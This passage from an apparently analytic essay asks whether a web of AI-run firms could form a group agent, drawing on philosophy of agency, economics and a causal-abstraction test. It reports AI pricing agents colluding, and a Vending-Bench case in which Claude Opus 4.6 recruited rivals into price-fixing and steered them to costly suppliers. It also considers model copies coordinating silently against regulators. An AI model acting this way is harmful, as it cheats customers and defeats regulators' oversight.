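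Arbitrage also does not change the firms' own beliefs. One firm may expect demand for steel to grow while another expects it to collapse, and the second may sell its mill to the first because of this. A board that disagreed in this way would have to settle on one view before the company could act. Firms in a market can trade without agreeing, and they might trade much less if they did agree. Kirman notes that economic models in which one individual represents everybody often contain no trade.

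The web has states that respond to the world and guide behaviour, and traders may keep them more consistent than many companies keep their records. But these states are far from being a set of views, because nothing in the web draws conclusions from them.

### What could the web be after?

The most obvious candidate for the web's goal is profit. Every firm pursues it, so perhaps the web as a whole does too. A textbook result seems to support this. If each firm is too small to affect prices and chooses the plan that earns it the most, their combined plans are what one profit-maximising firm would choose at the same prices if it owned all their technology. If some other combined plan earned more in total, at least one firm's part of it would earn more than the plan that firm chose, and the firm would have chosen that part instead. Payments between firms in the web cancel out in the total, because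 what one firm pays for steel another receives.

Two competing firms can make the same total output as a single owner of both would. Suppose making q units costs firm A q²/2 and firm B q². A firm that takes the price as given expands until its last unit costs as much as it sells for. The last unit costs q for firm A and 2q for firm B, so at a price of p, A makes p units and B makes p/2, for a total of 1.5p. A single owner of both factories would split any total output Q so that the last unit cost the same in each, with two thirds made in A's factory and one third in B's. The total cost would be (2Q/3)²/2 + (Q/3)² = Q²/3. The last unit would then cost 2Q/3, so at a price of p this owner would also make 1.5p units.

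Now suppose that customers will buy Q units in total at a price of 12 − Q. The two competing firms together make 7.2 units, sell them at 4.8 each and earn 17.28. Neither firm considers that every extra unit lowers the price of all the others. An owner pursuing the firms' joint profit would take this into account, make only 4.5 units, sell them at 7.5 each and earn 27.

| | Two competing firms | One owner pursuing joint profit |
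|---|---|---|
| Units from A and B | 4.8 and 2.4 | 3 and 1.5 |
| Price | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Profit from A | 11.52 | 18 |
| Profit from B | 5.76 | 9 |
| Joint profit | 17.28 | 27 |

Assuming that firms ignore their effect on the price is artificial for two firms but reasonable for a web of thousands. Even without that assumption, the two firms would not keep to the joint goal. If both were at the outputs in the right-hand column, A could raise its output from 3 to 3.5. The price would fall to 7, A's profit would rise from 18 to 18.375, and B's would fall from 9 to 8.25. The firms could both hold back output only if something bound them to do so, such as a cartel or a merger.

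The textbook result is therefore weaker than it sounds. At any given price the two firms behave like one company, but they pass up a change that would raise each firm's profit by 56 per cent, which an investor who owned both would insist on.

Maximising the combined gain of customers and firms is a goal that fits the firms' behaviour better. That gain is largest at 7.2 units, where the last unit costs exactly what a customer will pay for it. It is 43.2 there, compared with about 37.1 under the single owner. Economists count this as a virtue of competition. But if we give the two firms a joint goal because of how they behave, that goal includes benefiting their customers, which neither firm is trying to do. The combined gain also counts only what customers are able to pay. In Critch's story the customers are increasingly other AI-run firms, and people who have nothing to spend are not counted.

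All of this assumes that firms affect one another only through prices. Critch's firms deplete the same farmland and drinking water. If A's pumping makes water more expensive for B to reach and A doesn't pay for that, the two firms no longer act as a single owner would, because the owner would count B's extra cost. So the firms don't resemble a single agent in how they use shared resources, and people in the story die because they lack those resources.

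### Why buyers don't add up

Profits are easy to add up because they are all in money and every firm wants as much as it can get. Buyers are harder to combine because they want different things, their budgets are limited, and price changes make some richer and others poorer.

Kirman uses results that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s to explain how few properties of individual demand carry over to total demand. Each buyer starts with some goods and has consistent preferences. A buyer's excess demand is what the buyer wants at given prices, minus what the buyer already owns. Only three of its properties carry over to the total for all buyers. It changes continuously with prices, its total value at any given prices is zero, and it depends only on relative prices. Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, and any minimum price above zero,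 there is a population of such buyers whose total excess demand matches the function at all prices above that minimum.

Buyers who are each consistent can be inconsistent as a group. Imagine two traders. One owns 10 tonnes of steel and wants 4 units of energy, then as much steel as possible. The other owns 10 units of energy and wants 4 tonnes of steel, then as much energy as possible. When steel costs 2 and energy costs 1, together they want 12 tonnes of steel and 6 units of energy, which cost 30. They could have had 6 tonnes of steel and 12 units of energy for 24. When the prices are reversed, they want that second bundle, which now costs 30, while the first costs 24. Neither trader's preferences have changed, but a single buyer who made both choices would be inconsistent.

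The example also shows how prices can move the wrong way. The traders own 10 tonnes of steel. When steel costs twice as much as energy, they want 12 tonnes, and the shortage pushes the price of steel higher still, even though they would want exactly as much of each as they own if the two prices were equal.

Even buyers with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can produce any of these totals, as Kirman and Koch showed in 1986. And when the buyers' combined choices do look like one person's, that imaginary person's preferences may differ from theirs. Kirman describes an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another while every buyer prefers the other. According to Jackson and Yariv's more recent *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists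 only if people's utility functions are linear in what they receive.

This matters because Critch's companies, whose objectives are opaque, may not be textbook firms. A firm that earns money to spend on what its software favours, such as more factories of its own kind, counts as a buyer here. A web of such firms might not behave like a single company even at fixed prices. But competition might eliminate any firm that spent its earnings on anything other than staying profitable, in which case the textbook result would be a better guide. Critch's story is compatible with either possibility.

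Orderly behaviour in the web also doesn't show that an agent is behind it. Kirman reports an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which buyers' preferences are so widely spread that their total demand is very well behaved. The buyers only have to stay within their budgets, not maximise anything.

### Who could sign for the web?

The web copes with change better than the people who formed a chain to rescue a child. Nothing about that group determined what it would have done on a cliff, but we can predict that if a steelmaker fails, other steelmakers will fill its orders. Hayek attributes the steady flow of goods to adjustments of this kind, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". The web can adapt even when its individual firms can't. Kirman cites a 1955 result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed that if each firm follows one fixed production recipe and the recipes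 differ enough, the industry as a whole behaves as if it had a single flexible technology.

No one can make an agreement that binds the whole web. If a government offered the web land in exchange for leaving a river alone, thirty firms might sign. A thirty-first, perhaps founded the following month, could still pump from the river without breaking any promise, and would profit more because the others had stopped. A company, by contrast, remains bound by an agreement after the director who signed it leaves.

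A price can't serve as a signature either, because it isn't a pledge in Pettit's sense. If steel costs more on Tuesday than on Monday, nobody needs an excuse, because Monday's price was never a promise about Tuesday's. A firm can promise to deliver steel next year at a fixed price, but that promise is the firm's own, and the customer can sue only the firm.

Bond traders can cause a government to change its budget without passing judgement on it as a group. When they sell the government's bonds after a budget they dislike, its borrowing becomes more expensive, and the finance minister may withdraw the budget to win them back. But the minister is guessing how thousands of traders will react, and none of them can accept the new budget on behalf of the rest. By Pettit's conditions, the traders are further from being an agent than the rescuers on the beach, who at least shared an aim and a plan.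 The traders exhibit only aggregate agency. AI-run firms that depend on one another for parts under long contracts are more closely connected than bond traders. This makes the web harder to break up, but there is still no one who could accept an offer on behalf of all the firms.

The lack of a voice also limits how the web can correct itself. Directors who take a straw vote look for contradictions because their company can't act on both sides of one. An arbitrageur looks for profit and has no reason to care whether the web's plans fit together. Suppose a robot maker plans to double its output just as its only motor supplier plans to close. There is no price gap yet, so there is nothing to arbitrage. The conflict comes to light when motors run short, and then either somebody opens a new motor plant or the robot maker goes bankrupt. Markets often recover well from such mistakes, but only after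 somebody has lost money.

Many large companies are agents even though their divisions trade with one another at internal prices. This argument doesn't imply otherwise, because a head office can overrule those prices. It can keep a loss-making division open because the others need it, or tell two divisions to stop undercutting each other. A head office with that authority over firms A and B could have moved them from 7.2 units to 4.5.

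Pettit accepts that an ant colony pursues goals even though it has no spokesperson, so a defender of the web could compare it to a colony instead of a company. The comparison is fair for the members, since software that runs a firm may follow built-in dispositions much as an ant does. But those dispositions persist for different reasons. Most worker ants have no offspring, so their habits are passed on only if the colony does well. A firm survives on its own profits, so competition would lead firms to keep adopting a practice that enriched each firm that used it, even if the practice slowly ruined the web.

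### Strikers, pedestrians and the firms themselves

List's pedestrians, who don't form an agent, are a poor match for the web because they have no dealings with one another. The firms buy each other's steel and couldn't operate alone. His strikers, who don't form an agent either, intend to do something together, which the firms do not, but they don't depend on one another from day to day as the firms do.

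List's test, whether we need to treat a group as an agent to explain what it does, is harder to apply to the web. He relies on how economists model firms, but economists also model whole economies as one individual, which seems to imply that an economy is an agent too.

Kirman's article answers this well. He argues that economists adopted the single individual for convenience, because it gave their models neat equilibria, and that it often misleads them. For example, American households' spending varies less than a standard theory predicts for one consumer who receives the whole country's income. Economists devised elaborate accounts of how this consumer might interpret changes in income, but a model by Richard Clarida produces the smooth spending without them by including people of different ages who are otherwise the same. Kirman also reports a study of stock-market rules on buying with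 borrowed money. The rules affected only some investors, so an imaginary investor who matched the market before the change no longer matched it afterwards. A government could go wrong in the same way if it treated the web as one agent to predict its response to a tax on half its firms. By List's test, then, the web is not an agent, although List would call that conclusion provisional too.

The member firms have a much stronger claim to agency than the web does. List suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, since both involve agents that aren't individual human beings, and nothing in his three conditions requires a company's decisions to come from people. An AI-run firm has sales records and forecasts, pursues profit or something like it, and acts by placing orders and signing contracts. Even the small shop in Anthropic's office was ready to sign a contract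 for onions. Because Pettit reserves group agency for human beings, a firm with no people left in it might not be a group agent on his account, but it could still be an artificial agent, like the bottle-righting robot. Either way, the firm can own property, owe money and be sued. A regulator who wanted the firms to stop pumping from the river would have to write to each of them separately.

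## Would a looser test count the web as an agent?

List and Pettit developed their conditions with boards, courts and companies in mind, so a web without a board unsurprisingly fails them. Other writers use looser tests that consider only how a thing behaves. By those tests, the web could still count as an agent even though it has no procedure for forming views and nobody to sign on its behalf.

Two cases help in comparing these accounts. Engineers dam a river, and the water rises until it spills through a gap in the hills and carries on to the sea. A government announces that from next year it will fine firms that pump from the river, and a steel firm reads the announcement and orders equipment to recycle its water. Both get past an obstacle, but few people would call the river an agent. A good test should distinguish the river from the firm, and we can then ask which of them the web resembles.

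### Predicting a thing by its beliefs and desires

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it up. Or we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its place in the world, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a rule of thumb, Dennett assumes that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has allowed it to learn.

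In his view, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense. The steel firm qualifies easily, because an outsider who knows that it wants profit and follows government announcements can predict that it will cut its pumping without knowing anything about its software or staff.

This test may let in too much. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, to thermostats, and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician helped protect Dennett's water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. Dennett also notes that we could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He replies that the strategy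 adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and picked its beliefs to fit.

The same reply applies to the river. Someone with a map who knows only that water runs downhill can predict that the water will get round the dam, just as someone who treats the river as wanting to reach the sea can. The person with the map can also predict where the water will spill over and roughly when, and will be right in cases where a prediction based on the supposed desire would be wrong. If the lowest gap in the hills leads into a closed basin, the water flows into the basin, even if a gap one metre higher leads to the sea. List puts the solar system, volcanoes and the earth's atmosphere in the same class, as things that we explain better by physical laws.

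The philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds a condition that helps to explain the difference. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he argues that talk of goals is justified when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, and a purely chemical account would be unlikely to reveal what these episodes have in common. A single mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, and the same is true of the river. The steel firm might learn of the fine from an official letter, a newspaper or a worried bank. Each would lead to the same order for recycling equipment because they all carry the same news, not because of any physical feature they share.

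### Interpreting groups

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen extended this approach to organisations. In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), she considers how Ford will respond to a rise in fuel prices. Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles and believes that people buy fewer of them when fuel is expensive, so we can predict that it will discount them. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she defends the view that certain groups are literally agents.

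Sceptics reply that we are really predicting Ford's executives. We can usually predict when the car in front will stop, but we don't conclude that the car has beliefs, because somebody is driving it. This is a fair objection to treating a small firm as an agent if it does whatever its owner wants. It is weaker against Ford, since an outsider may not know who the executives are and would make the same prediction if the company replaced them all. An entirely AI-run firm has no human in charge, though a sceptic could still say that the agent is the software rather than the firm.

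Moen raises a different difficulty in *Redundant Group Agency*. Members often have a reason to vote against their real opinion on one question to get their way on another, and the group may then form false beliefs. In the example of the three directors and their factory, director A expects demand to grow but opposes the factory because it will be late. If A votes that demand will not grow, the company records that as its view, although two of the three directors believe the opposite. An outsider who trusts the record will expect the company to turn down other projects that depend on demand, and may be wrong, because A has no reason to repeat the false vote. Treating a group as an agent therefore predicts its behavior well only if its procedures are hard for members to manipulate.

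Other critics object to inferring beliefs from behaviour at all. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's view that only a conscious mind literally has intentions. On his view, groups have them in an "as-if" sense, either because they resemble people or because somebody, such as a legislature, has declared that we must treat them as having intentions. Velasquez may be right, but as-if intentions are enough for many purposes. A regulator can deter a company that behaves as if it wanted to avoid fines, whether or not anything in it is conscious.

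Tollefsen's own test is also stricter than the slogan about prediction suggests. According to *Interpreting Organizations*, an interpretable agent must have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility. Tollefsen argues that organisations have one. The web doesn't, for the same reasons it has no voice, so it fails her test too.

Dennett's original version gives a more mixed result. If we treat the web as a single agent that wants to keep producing, we will correctly predict that it finds tin elsewhere when a mine closes and reroutes its goods when a port shuts. This is a handy shortcut for someone who cannot see inside the firms, but we could have made the same predictions from the fact that each firm wants profit. The shortcut also fails when only some of the firms know something. If one firm knows that a river is running dry, Dennett's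 rule of thumb would credit the web with that belief, and we would wrongly expect all building on the banks to stop. The web is predictable as an agent only over a narrow range, so it is more like a thermostat than like Ford.

### A test with two causal models

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a mathematical form to the idea that we can predict some groups' behavior by treating each group as a single agent. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently combine into an agent with goals that none of the systems has. They do not claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency.

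They start from a detailed model of all the individual agents. Some variables represent what happens, such as how much a firm produces. Others represent the rules behind these events, such as the tax schedule or a firm's policy, which specifies what the firm would do in each situation it might observe. Policies can depend on the other rules, so a firm may adopt a new policy when the tax schedule changes. A policy counts as an agent relative to a utility function, which scores the possible outcomes, if it always responds to the other rules as someone rationally pursuing a high score would. In the main version, this means choosing whatever has the highest expected score given everyone else's policies.

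Next comes a simpler model with one agent where the group was, and a translation between the two models. Part of the translation, written τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example by adding up the firms' outputs. The other part, ω, turns interventions on the members into interventions on the single agent. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

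τ(outcome of the detailed model under y) = outcome of the simple model under ω(y).

The model of the members and the model of the single agent must agree both when nobody intervenes and when someone does, so matching past behaviour is not enough. An experimenter who changes the members and then summarises the result must get the same answer as one who makes the corresponding change to the single agent.

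A group can pass this test with a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues show this for a common machine-learning design called actor-critic. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will earn, and the actor's is to pick the action with the highest prediction. Suppose one action earns a reward 30 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. The critic learns these figures and the actor takes the second action. If someone then raises the first action's rate to 80 per cent, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches. A single agent that wanted only reward would have made the same choices, and the paper proves that modelling the pair as one agent is a valid abstraction. So the firms' lack of a common aim doesn't settle whether the web is an agent on this account.

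Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if a utility function gives every outcome the same score, every policy is equally good, so the definition counts anything, even a brick, as a perfectly rational agent. Describing something this way predicts nothing about its behaviour. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs under at least two settings of the other rules. This excludes the brick, but not something whose policy changes haphazardly, which would still be perfectly rational under a constant score. So an experimenter has to name a goal in advance and check the group's behaviour against it.

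The steel firm is a non-trivial agent. Its order book and the water in the river are the same as before, but its plan is different because the rule about fines has changed. The river always takes the lowest route the land allows. If the government decided to drain the basin on the far side of the hills, the water would still spill over in the same place. The result depends on how the modeller sorts the variables. Someone who listed the shape of the land among the rules would see the river's path change with them, and could describe the river as an agent that prefers low gaps. To tell the firm from the river, we have to change the consequences of an action while leaving the immediate surroundings alone.

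This test is stricter than Pettit's in one respect. Pettit counts a robot that rights fallen bottles as an agent, but if the robot's program is fixed, its policy never changes, so it is not a non-trivial agent under this test.

Proposition 16 extends the point to groups. If the members' policies never change in response to the other rules, the group they form is at most a trivial agent. The proposition assumes that every setting of the simple model's rules corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one, and that the simple model distinguishes all the situations the group might observe. Without the second assumption, a fixed policy could seem to change. For example, if a shop puts out umbrellas when it rains but never when it snows, and the simple model records both as "wet weather", the shop will seem to change its policy between a rainy month and a snowy one.

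By this result, a thousand trading programs with fixed rules could not together form a non-trivial agent unless the simple model lost some detail about what they observe. Critch's firms constantly revise their policies, so the proposition does not settle whether they could form one. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of a theorem that rules out collective agency, and say that a more complete theory is still needed.

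### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the test in a simulation. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each vote on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from some pollution by their own country but lose from the world total. Each citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their own country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The interventions lower the value of a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

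The simple model has only five agents, one for each country, with utilities of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country maximises this by setting q = A/2B − (D/B)Q, so it pollutes less when the world total is higher. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sample interventions to map changes in the citizens' preferences to changes in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the level of pollution without any intervention.

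| | VCG voting | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error with one agent per country | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Change in error | Down 95.0% | Down 88.6% | Up 9.3% |

Under VCG voting, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, with A, B and D as the sums of a, b and d. Each country was therefore certain to act like a single agent, and the small remaining error comes from the network's learning. Median voting is a more informative test because the median citizen may change when preferences change, so a country isn't guaranteed to act like a single agent. The one-agent model still removed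 most of the error.

Under random dictatorship, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country. The country does exactly what that person wants, so each time it is as goal-directed as any individual. But someone who knows only which citizens the tax affected can't tell whose goals the country will have, and the one-agent model did worse than the baseline.

The same citizens made up countries that were easy or hard to predict as agents, depending on how they combined their votes. This fits List and Pettit's emphasis on procedures. We can't infer much about real countries from this result, since the researchers chose the citizens' utilities and assumed everyone votes in equilibrium, meaning nobody could do better by changing only their own vote. They offer it as a proof of concept. They also don't say how small the error has to be before a group counts as an agent, and any cut-off would be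 somewhat arbitrary.

### Critch's definition

Critch suggests an even looser definition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, for processes that run on other agents, which he calls hosts. Such a process could count as an agent if its boundary, the line between it and its surroundings, cuts across the boundaries of its hosts, and if it tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one host. A company meets both conditions because it includes an accountant's working day but not her family life, and it carries on when she is ill.

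The web meets these conditions too. It includes a firm's purchases and deliveries but not everything the firm does, and other suppliers fill the gap when one firm closes. A river has no hosts, so the definition doesn't apply to it. But a traffic jam meets the conditions, even though we can warn only its drivers, and not the jam itself, about roadworks ahead. The jam includes only what drivers do on one stretch of road, and it lasts while cars leave at the front and others join at the back.

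Critch's definition picks out robustness, and a thing can be robust without pursuing anything. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from wherever we push it. Dennett describes something similar in people. In a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, he writes that some patterns in human affairs impose themselves "with great vigor", absorbing disturbances that might as well be random, and that we describe these patterns in terms of beliefs and desires. But this robustness is only half of what makes us call people agents. A commuter gets to work despite a cancelled train, but she also stays at home if she hears that the office is on fire, whereas the marble would roll to the bottom of the bowl whatever was there.

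Critch offers the definition to readers who want to see such processes as agents, and thinks it might suggest interesting research, but he avoids it in his own scenarios because he finds it more confusing than helpful. When he writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether firms automate management or engineering first, he puts the verb in quotation marks, and he warns against treating the process as a person. He wants people to look for control loops beyond the agents they usually consider. People can weaken competition without identifying any goals behind it. Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for firms to interact, while also giving the individual agents strong preferences against harming humanity.

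### Threatening the web

Jørgensen and colleagues propose using their framework on groups of agents built from language models, but leave this to future work. For a web of firms, experimenters would simulate an economy of some hundreds of AI-run firms as the detailed model. The simple model would replace the firms with one agent, whose goal the experimenters would name beforehand, such as the firms' total output or combined profit. They would tax some firms, close a supplier or raise the price of energy, and use part of the results to fit the translation between the two models. Then they would test how well the one-agent model predicted the effects of interventions not used in the fitting. They would have to let the economy settle after each change, because the framework describes groups in equilibrium, not firms still learning from one another.

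Changing costs and demand would not be enough to test whether the web is an agent. In the steel example, the two competing firms produced exactly what a single owner maximizing the combined gain of firms and customers would have chosen, and this stays true if either firm's costs change. A web of small firms might pass such an experiment without being any more of an agent than an ordinary market. The test needs interventions that a single agent would handle differently from a market, such as a threat to all the firms at once.

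Suppose a thousand firms each pump one unit of water and earn 10 from it. The government threatens to fine every firm 100 if together they pump more than 900 units. A single owner of all the firms would cut back to 900 units and earn 9,000, since ignoring the threat would bring in 10,000 and cost 100,000 in fines. A separately owned firm that expects the others to keep pumping has no reason to stop, because the total would still be 999 and it would lose its 10 as well as paying the fine. Pumping exactly 900 units in total is also a stable outcome, because one more unit from any firm would trigger the fine, but no firm can bring this about alone.

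Jørgensen and colleagues give a small example with the same structure. Two agents with one shared goal each choose 0 or 1. They score 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both have chosen 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1 for each, so the pair fails the test even though its members want the same thing. The pair passes if each member chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. The thousand firms are less likely to pass than this pair, since each firm cares only about its own profit.

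A fine on each firm that pumps more than 0.9 units would work, because each firm can avoid it by its own decision. We could also threaten one firm over another's conduct. If a regulator tells a company that it will close the northern plant unless the southern plant stops pumping, the head office will weigh the two plants against each other. If the regulator makes the same threat about two independent steel firms, the southern firm may be glad to lose a competitor. The southern firm might give in if the northern firm supplied it with parts it couldn't get elsewhere, but it would be protecting its own supplies, and firms that bought nothing from the northern firm would ignore the threat.

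## What could turn the web into a group agent?

A web of firms linked only by trade has prices that respond to events, but it has no goal of its own, no procedure for reaching a common view, and nobody who can make promises on its behalf. Firms also merge, form cartels, come under one owner and buy the same software, and each of these could give the web some of what it lacks.

### Merger

A merger supplies all of this at once, because the head office sets a goal for the whole company, combines facts from different divisions, and signs contracts that bind them all. If a robot maker that plans to double its output merges with a motor supplier that plans to close, one office has both plans and can notice the conflict before the motors run out. But the merger also replaces the web with one large company and whoever still trades with it.

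Profit alone may not lead the firms to become a group agent. *Losses from Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that a merger between competitors can leave them worse off. Suppose ten identical firms make a product at no cost, customers buy Q units at a price of 12 − Q, and each firm chooses its output taking the others' outputs as given. Each firm earns about 1.19. If eight of them merge, the new company cuts output to raise the price, and the two outsiders expand. The merged company earns 9, whereas the eight firms earned 9.52 in total before. If nine merge, they earn 16 instead of 10.71. In this model, a merger raises the merging firms' combined profit only if it includes nearly all the firms at once.

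The model leaves out cost savings, a common reason for real mergers. Two AI-run firms might combine much more cheaply than two companies with separate staffs and habits, which would make piecemeal mergers more attractive. Even then, the likely result is a few very large companies that still compete with one another.

### Cartels

Firms can pursue their joint profit without merging. If five steelmakers agree on a price, they have a common aim and plan, so they have shared agency, like the people who formed a chain to rescue a child. But the agreement covers only the price of steel under present conditions. If a new steelmaker opens or demand halves, nothing about the group determines what it will do.

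A cartel comes closer to being a group agent if it sets up an office that revises quotas, holds votes and fines members who cheat. It then has a lasting goal, a way of forming views, and a way to bargain with customers or governments. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, has a secretariat, and its members set production targets at conferences. But its decisions must be unanimous, and members often pump more than they agreed to.

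A cartel's agency is also narrow. The steelmakers' office would have views about steel output but not about what its members do to a river. Having a cartel in every trade wouldn't unite the web either, because the steel cartel would want high steel prices and the robot makers' cartel would want low ones. A single cartel for the whole web would have to settle such conflicts, and a body with the power to do that would be hard to distinguish from a head office.

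### High prices without an agreement

Rivals can sometimes keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month at a high price and 6 at the competitive price, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 15 a month until the other responds. If the other responds after one month by charging the competitive price from then on, the undercutter gains 5 in the first month and loses 4 in every later one, so it is worse off overall after two months of retaliation. A seller who expects this has a reason to keep its price high.

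*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that simple programs can learn to collude by themselves. Two programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each kept a table estimating its long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the prices both had charged in the previous round. It tried prices at random at first, corrected its estimates from the profits it made, and gradually stopped experimenting. The programs could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

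After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a single owner of both firms would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and after a short price war both raised their prices back towards the old level. With three firms the profit figure fell to 64 per cent and with four to 56 per cent, so we can infer little from this result about a market with hundreds of sellers.

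Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents kept written notes on their plans from round to round, and their prices soon rose above the competitive level. Prices were high under two slightly different versions of the instructions, but higher under the one that warned against undermining profitability than under the one that pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The researchers also found evidence that the agents' concern about price wars helped to keep prices up.

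These results go beyond correlation, because each seller responds to what the other does, but it is less clear that they amount to shared agency. The programs in the 2020 experiment used a table of numbers and did not represent their rivals as having plans. The language models did write about their rivals, but each planned only for itself. *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency* opposes a sharp line between having shared agency and lacking it. It argues that the capacities for acting together evolved step by step and that some of them should appear in other animals. On that view, the pricing agents might have some of the capacities that shared agency requires.

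Two colluding sellers also look more like one agent than two competing sellers do, since they charge nearly what a single owner would. The difference would show if one seller's factory became much more expensive to run. A single owner of both factories might close it and make everything in the other, but an independent seller won't close its factory to raise its rival's profit unless the rival pays it to.

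Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* that simulated sellers were more prone to collude when they could communicate directly. Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, also runs a simulated contest in which AI models operate competing vending machines. It reports in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into fixing prices, at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers and kept the good ones to itself. The four models shared agency in a fairly plain sense when they agreed on prices, but the trick with the suppliers shows that they had little else in common.

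### One planner behind many firms

A single owner could give a thousand firms a common goal and tell them how to pursue it, but then the agent may just be the owner. Pettit makes the same point about a group that follows one spokesperson, where the agent may just be that individual with many helpers. If a planning system directed all the firms in the web, it would be more natural to call the planner an agent that acts through the firms than to call the web an agent.

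The planner would need to give few orders. Pettit distinguishes hands-on control from control at arm's length, in which a spokesperson lets standard routines run but watches and stands ready to intervene. Firms under arm's-length control could trade at market prices on most days and look like an ordinary web. A regulator might detect the control only by threatening one firm over another's conduct, for example by threatening a northern mill over a southern mill's pumping and seeing whether the southern mill stopped.

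Weaker forms of common ownership affect the firms' goals without giving them a planner. Large investment funds, for example, hold shares in several competing companies. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that this made tickets on the average US airline route 3 to 7 per cent more expensive than under separate ownership. Other economists dispute the estimate. If it is right, common ownership makes the airlines compete less hard, but the funds still don't run an airline together.

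Central planning may be easier for AI systems than it has been for people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, points out that large organisations need many layers of management because people exchange information slowly. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly. This weakens Hayek's argument that nobody ever has all the relevant facts together, at least where firms are willing to share them. Competing firms have good reasons to keep their costs and plans private, so planning across them would probably require a common owner or a software supplier that saw all their data. A supplier would be acting as a planner if it used its customers' combined data to set prices for all of them, but not if it only sold them the same program.

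### Copies of the same model

In Critch's story the same management software spreads through nearly every industry, so the web's firms might run on copies of one model and act alike without communicating. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models agreed most often, and the overlap persisted between models from different providers. Copies of a single model presumably share even more errors.

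Firms that run the same software may act alike because their decisions have a common cause. If a thousand steel firms wrongly expect demand to collapse because their shared software made a mistake, they will all sell at once, and an outsider may suspect a conspiracy, even though the firms haven't pooled any information. Identical software doesn't give the firms a common goal either. When two copies of a chess program play each other, each tries to beat the other.

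Acting alike matters more if each copy knows about the others. Take again the thousand firms that each earn 10 from pumping a unit of water and will each be fined 100 if the total exceeds 900. A copy could reason that the others run the same software on the same facts and so will choose whatever it chooses, instead of treating their decisions as settled. If it decides to stop pumping, all thousand will stop. But if it decides to pump with a probability of 86 per cent, each copy will draw its own random number and about 860 firms will pump. The total will then exceed 900 roughly once in 10,000 times, and each firm will earn about 8.6 on average, against 9 under a single owner.

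So copies of the same AI could respond to a threat against all of them almost as one owner would, without sending a message. This is the best argument that firms with no common management could still behave as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' test can give different results under different notions of rationality, and they think the choice of notion may be particularly relevant to AI agents that interact with copies of themselves.

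The case depends on the firms having the same data and instructions, and on their software reasoning in this unusual way. A firm that knew something the others didn't about its own stretch of river could not assume they would decide as it did. Since each copy works for its own company, threatening the northern mill would still not influence the southern one. The copies would care about one another's fate only if they shared a final goal, such as the total output of all the firms. They would then be like members of a team, who may still have to work out who does what.

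### Selection among groups of firms

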